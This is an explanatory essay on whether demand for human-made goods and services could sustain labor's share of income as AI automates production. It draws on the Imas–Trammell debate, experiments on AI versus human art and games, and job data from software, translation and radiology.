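As with the bounded formula at the beginning of this reference, people end up spending almost none of their budget on the plentiful machine-made goods, even though those goods provide 94 percent of their utility in the last row.

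Workers would do worse in this example if people never tired of machine-made goods. If the first part of the formula were 10 times the logarithm of *K*, human services would take 3.5 percent of spending no matter how much machines produced. If the value of machine-made goods fell even more slowly, that share would shrink toward zero as output grew.

Human services are also a luxury in the example. Suppose there are five machine-made goods and one unit of human services per person. Someone with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys no human services, the average person spends about half their budget on them, and a very rich person spends about five-sixths.

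These percentages are shares of consumer spending, not of national income. If owners kept buying new machines built by other machines, workers would receive none of that money, and labor's share of national income would be lower than the percentages in the table.

### Paying for a person

Imas expects AI to shift spending toward teachers, therapists, nurses, chefs, performers and other workers whose presence is part of what customers value. These workers needn't do the whole job. In Patel's podcast interview *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas describes a doctor whose only remaining tasks are to deliver the diagnosis and support the patient. The doctor would keep the job if patients would pay enough extra for a person to do this.

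Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. This is weak evidence that customers value human service for its own sake, because the baristas may have provided better service than the machines.

In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They bid 44 percent more for a human-made print when it was the only copy rather than one of many, and 21 percent more for an AI-made print. Imas suggests that anything AI helps to make feels easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

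In the interview with Patel, Imas instead says that the number of copies made no difference to bids for AI-made prints, so the size of the effect is unclear. In both accounts, exclusivity adds more value to human-made art than to AI-made art. But this doesn't show that people would spend a growing share of their budgets on human-made things as they became richer.

In other studies, researchers show people the same work with different labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people rated paintings as less beautiful, less profound and worth less when told that AI had made them. The preference for human work may depend on comparing it with AI art. Columbia Business School describes research in which people valued a human-made work more highly when they saw it alongside art labeled as AI-made, but not when nobody mentioned AI.

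An experiment with computer games found no such preference. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies with 1,025 people. Some participants designed simple games with help from an AI coding agent. An AI also designed games on its own, with only one attempt at each design and no way to play the result. Buyers then said how much of their own earnings, up to $1, they would pay to play a new game instead of the basic version.

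In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. In a later study, games by professionals in creative industries also sold for less than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed each game made no clear difference. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than people's without labels and 6.0 cents more with them. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help people's games either. Without labels, buyers couldn't tell the games apart. They gave the AI's games a 59 percent chance of being human-designed and people's games a 58 percent chance.

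This is stronger evidence about buying than ratings of paintings are, because people paid real money. But they played each game for only about a minute and never met the designer, and the human designers had also used AI. The result may apply to much everyday creative work but not to therapy or live music. Conlon and Schwardmann note that a personal connection between producers and customers might create a preference for human work that labels don't.

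### What else people might buy

Trammell expects demand for human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall in the labor share, but not to stop the share from eventually approaching zero. One reason is that many other things will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches, clear flight paths for private jets and products under patent. People who had enough of what machines could mass-produce might spend their money on these rather than on human-intrinsic goods. Mining now accounts for 1.2 percent of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6 percent.

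Human services also take up customers' time, even when they are free. As machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more by spending an hour at a live concert. Trammell gives the example of people who would choose Waymo's driverless cars even if Uber were free. Similarly, a human-cooked meal uses up appetite that a diner could save for a better meal. This argument is weaker for services people value mainly for the company, such as dinner with a friend who cooks, because machines might never offer a better way to spend that hour.

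Trammell's third reason is that inventors will find new uses for machines, and he compares human labor to Coca-Cola. Americans drink far more soda per person than they did a century ago, but original Coke's share of soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today because rivals invented new drinks. If rivals had only made more 7Up, people would have tired of it and paid more for Coke. People value Coke for being Coke, as they may value a singer for being human, but they still spent more on other things. Trammell concedes that even enormous spending might never produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi play soccer or Magnus Carlsen play chess.

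Imas, by contrast, argues that machine-made shirts and chairs replaced handmade ones when most households had little money, so people may return to human-made things once they can easily afford them. He notes that billionaires already buy handmade clothes, original art and hand-prepared food.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replies that what rich people buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are equally rich, because people will have invented new goods by then. Someone in medieval England with forty times the average income might have spent much of it on servants and musicians. We could infer little from that about how an American with an income of $40,000 spends it today, because the American can buy things that didn't exist then.

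Trammell has the stronger argument about the long run, because Imas's evidence doesn't show how people will respond to goods that don't yet exist. Imas agrees in the interview with Patel that the labor share would fall to zero if new machine-made goods arrived quickly enough and new human services didn't. But people might also create new human services. Imas notes in the essay that about six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940.

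His main claim is narrower: he expects spending and jobs in rich countries to move toward human services as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, even if the labor share falls. He adds that labor will remain a substantial part of the economy, and Trammell still disagrees with him about that. The more human-centered sectors, including education, care and hospitality, already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of these workers do things machines can't yet do, so the figure doesn't show how many customers would insist on a person if they had a choice.

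### Richer households and a falling labor share

In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), which Imas and Trammell both cite, Hubmer used data on American consumer spending to show that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labor to produce. Economic growth should therefore raise the labor share. Yet the labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026).

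Hubmer's explanation is that technology expanded the role of machines in production enough to more than offset the change in what people bought. Suppose a country divides its spending equally between restaurant meals, where labor receives 70 percent of the money, and furniture, where it receives 50 percent. Labor's overall share is then 60 percent. If rising incomes increase restaurants' share of spending to 60 percent, labor's overall share rises to 62 percent. But if machines also lower labor's share by 10 percentage points in each industry, the overall share falls to 52 percent.

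Trammell thinks new products explain much of this. Hubmer's model has a fixed list of 362 goods, but each is a category whose contents keep changing, and newer products tend to rely more on capital. Hubmer did not test this interpretation. Some economists also doubt that the labor share has fallen much. In the interview with Patel, Imas mentions research that found no decline when it used the same accounting methods throughout.

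Hubmer's finding about richer households doesn't show whether they want human-intrinsic goods. A family may hire a nanny because it values her as a person, or because no machine can safely look after a toddler. Both reasons raise spending on labor today, but only the first would protect her job under full automation.

### Software, translation and radiology so far

AI already does much of the work in some occupations, so we can see whether cheaper output has raised or lowered demand for workers. Employment in software engineering was still growing in spring 2026, according to The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026). Imas told Patel that hiring of junior developers might be slightly below its earlier trend, while demand for senior ones had, if anything, risen. A brief from Stanford's SIEPR research institute also describes some evidence that AI may be reducing demand for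 young white-collar workers.

The economist Luis Garicano told Yascha Mounk that the amount of translation work hadn't dropped, although translation "seems like a solved problem." Translators could still be earning less for that work, or now mostly correcting machine translations.

Radiology is the best-known case because the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace all radiologists within five years. Instead, the number of consultant radiologists in the United Kingdom rose 48 percent, from 3,318 in 2015 to 4,923 in 2024, according to UnHerd. In the United States, the number of radiologists has grown by 17 percent since 2016, and their average salary has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000, according to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*.

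These figures refute Hinton's forecast, but they don't show that demand for radiologists would survive open competition with AI. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* checked a random sample of ten AI radiology products and found that patients couldn't legally use any of them on their own. It also notes that limits on training and licensing keep radiologists scarce. If hospitals already want more radiologists than they can find, demand could fall considerably before anyone lost a job.

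Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the findings on AI and employment inconclusive so far and says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups of workers. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes a panel of 16 economists who all expected AI to raise productivity but disagreed about its effect on jobs. Five predicted a net loss, eight no change and two a net gain.

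We can't use employment figures from these occupations to predict what would happen under full automation, because people still do the parts of the work that AI can't or isn't allowed to do. If AI takes over nine of a job's ten equally long tasks, each worker can spend all day on the tenth and complete ten times as many jobs. Employment doesn't fall if customers buy ten times as much (the same rule applied in textiles and steel). Once AI can do the tenth task too, extra sales no longer require extra workers.

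Firms might avoid hiring people even for tasks at which people still have a comparative advantage. Patel suggests that companies will design production around AI systems that work thousands of times faster than people. One slow or unreliable person could then hold up the rest of production and cost the firm more than it saved by hiring them.

Chess is a closer test of full automation, because computers have long played better than any person. Trammell notes that people still spend more in total on watching humans play than on watching computers. But he warns that a few top entertainers might earn most of the money in markets like this, in which case everyone else's wages could become a tiny share of national income.
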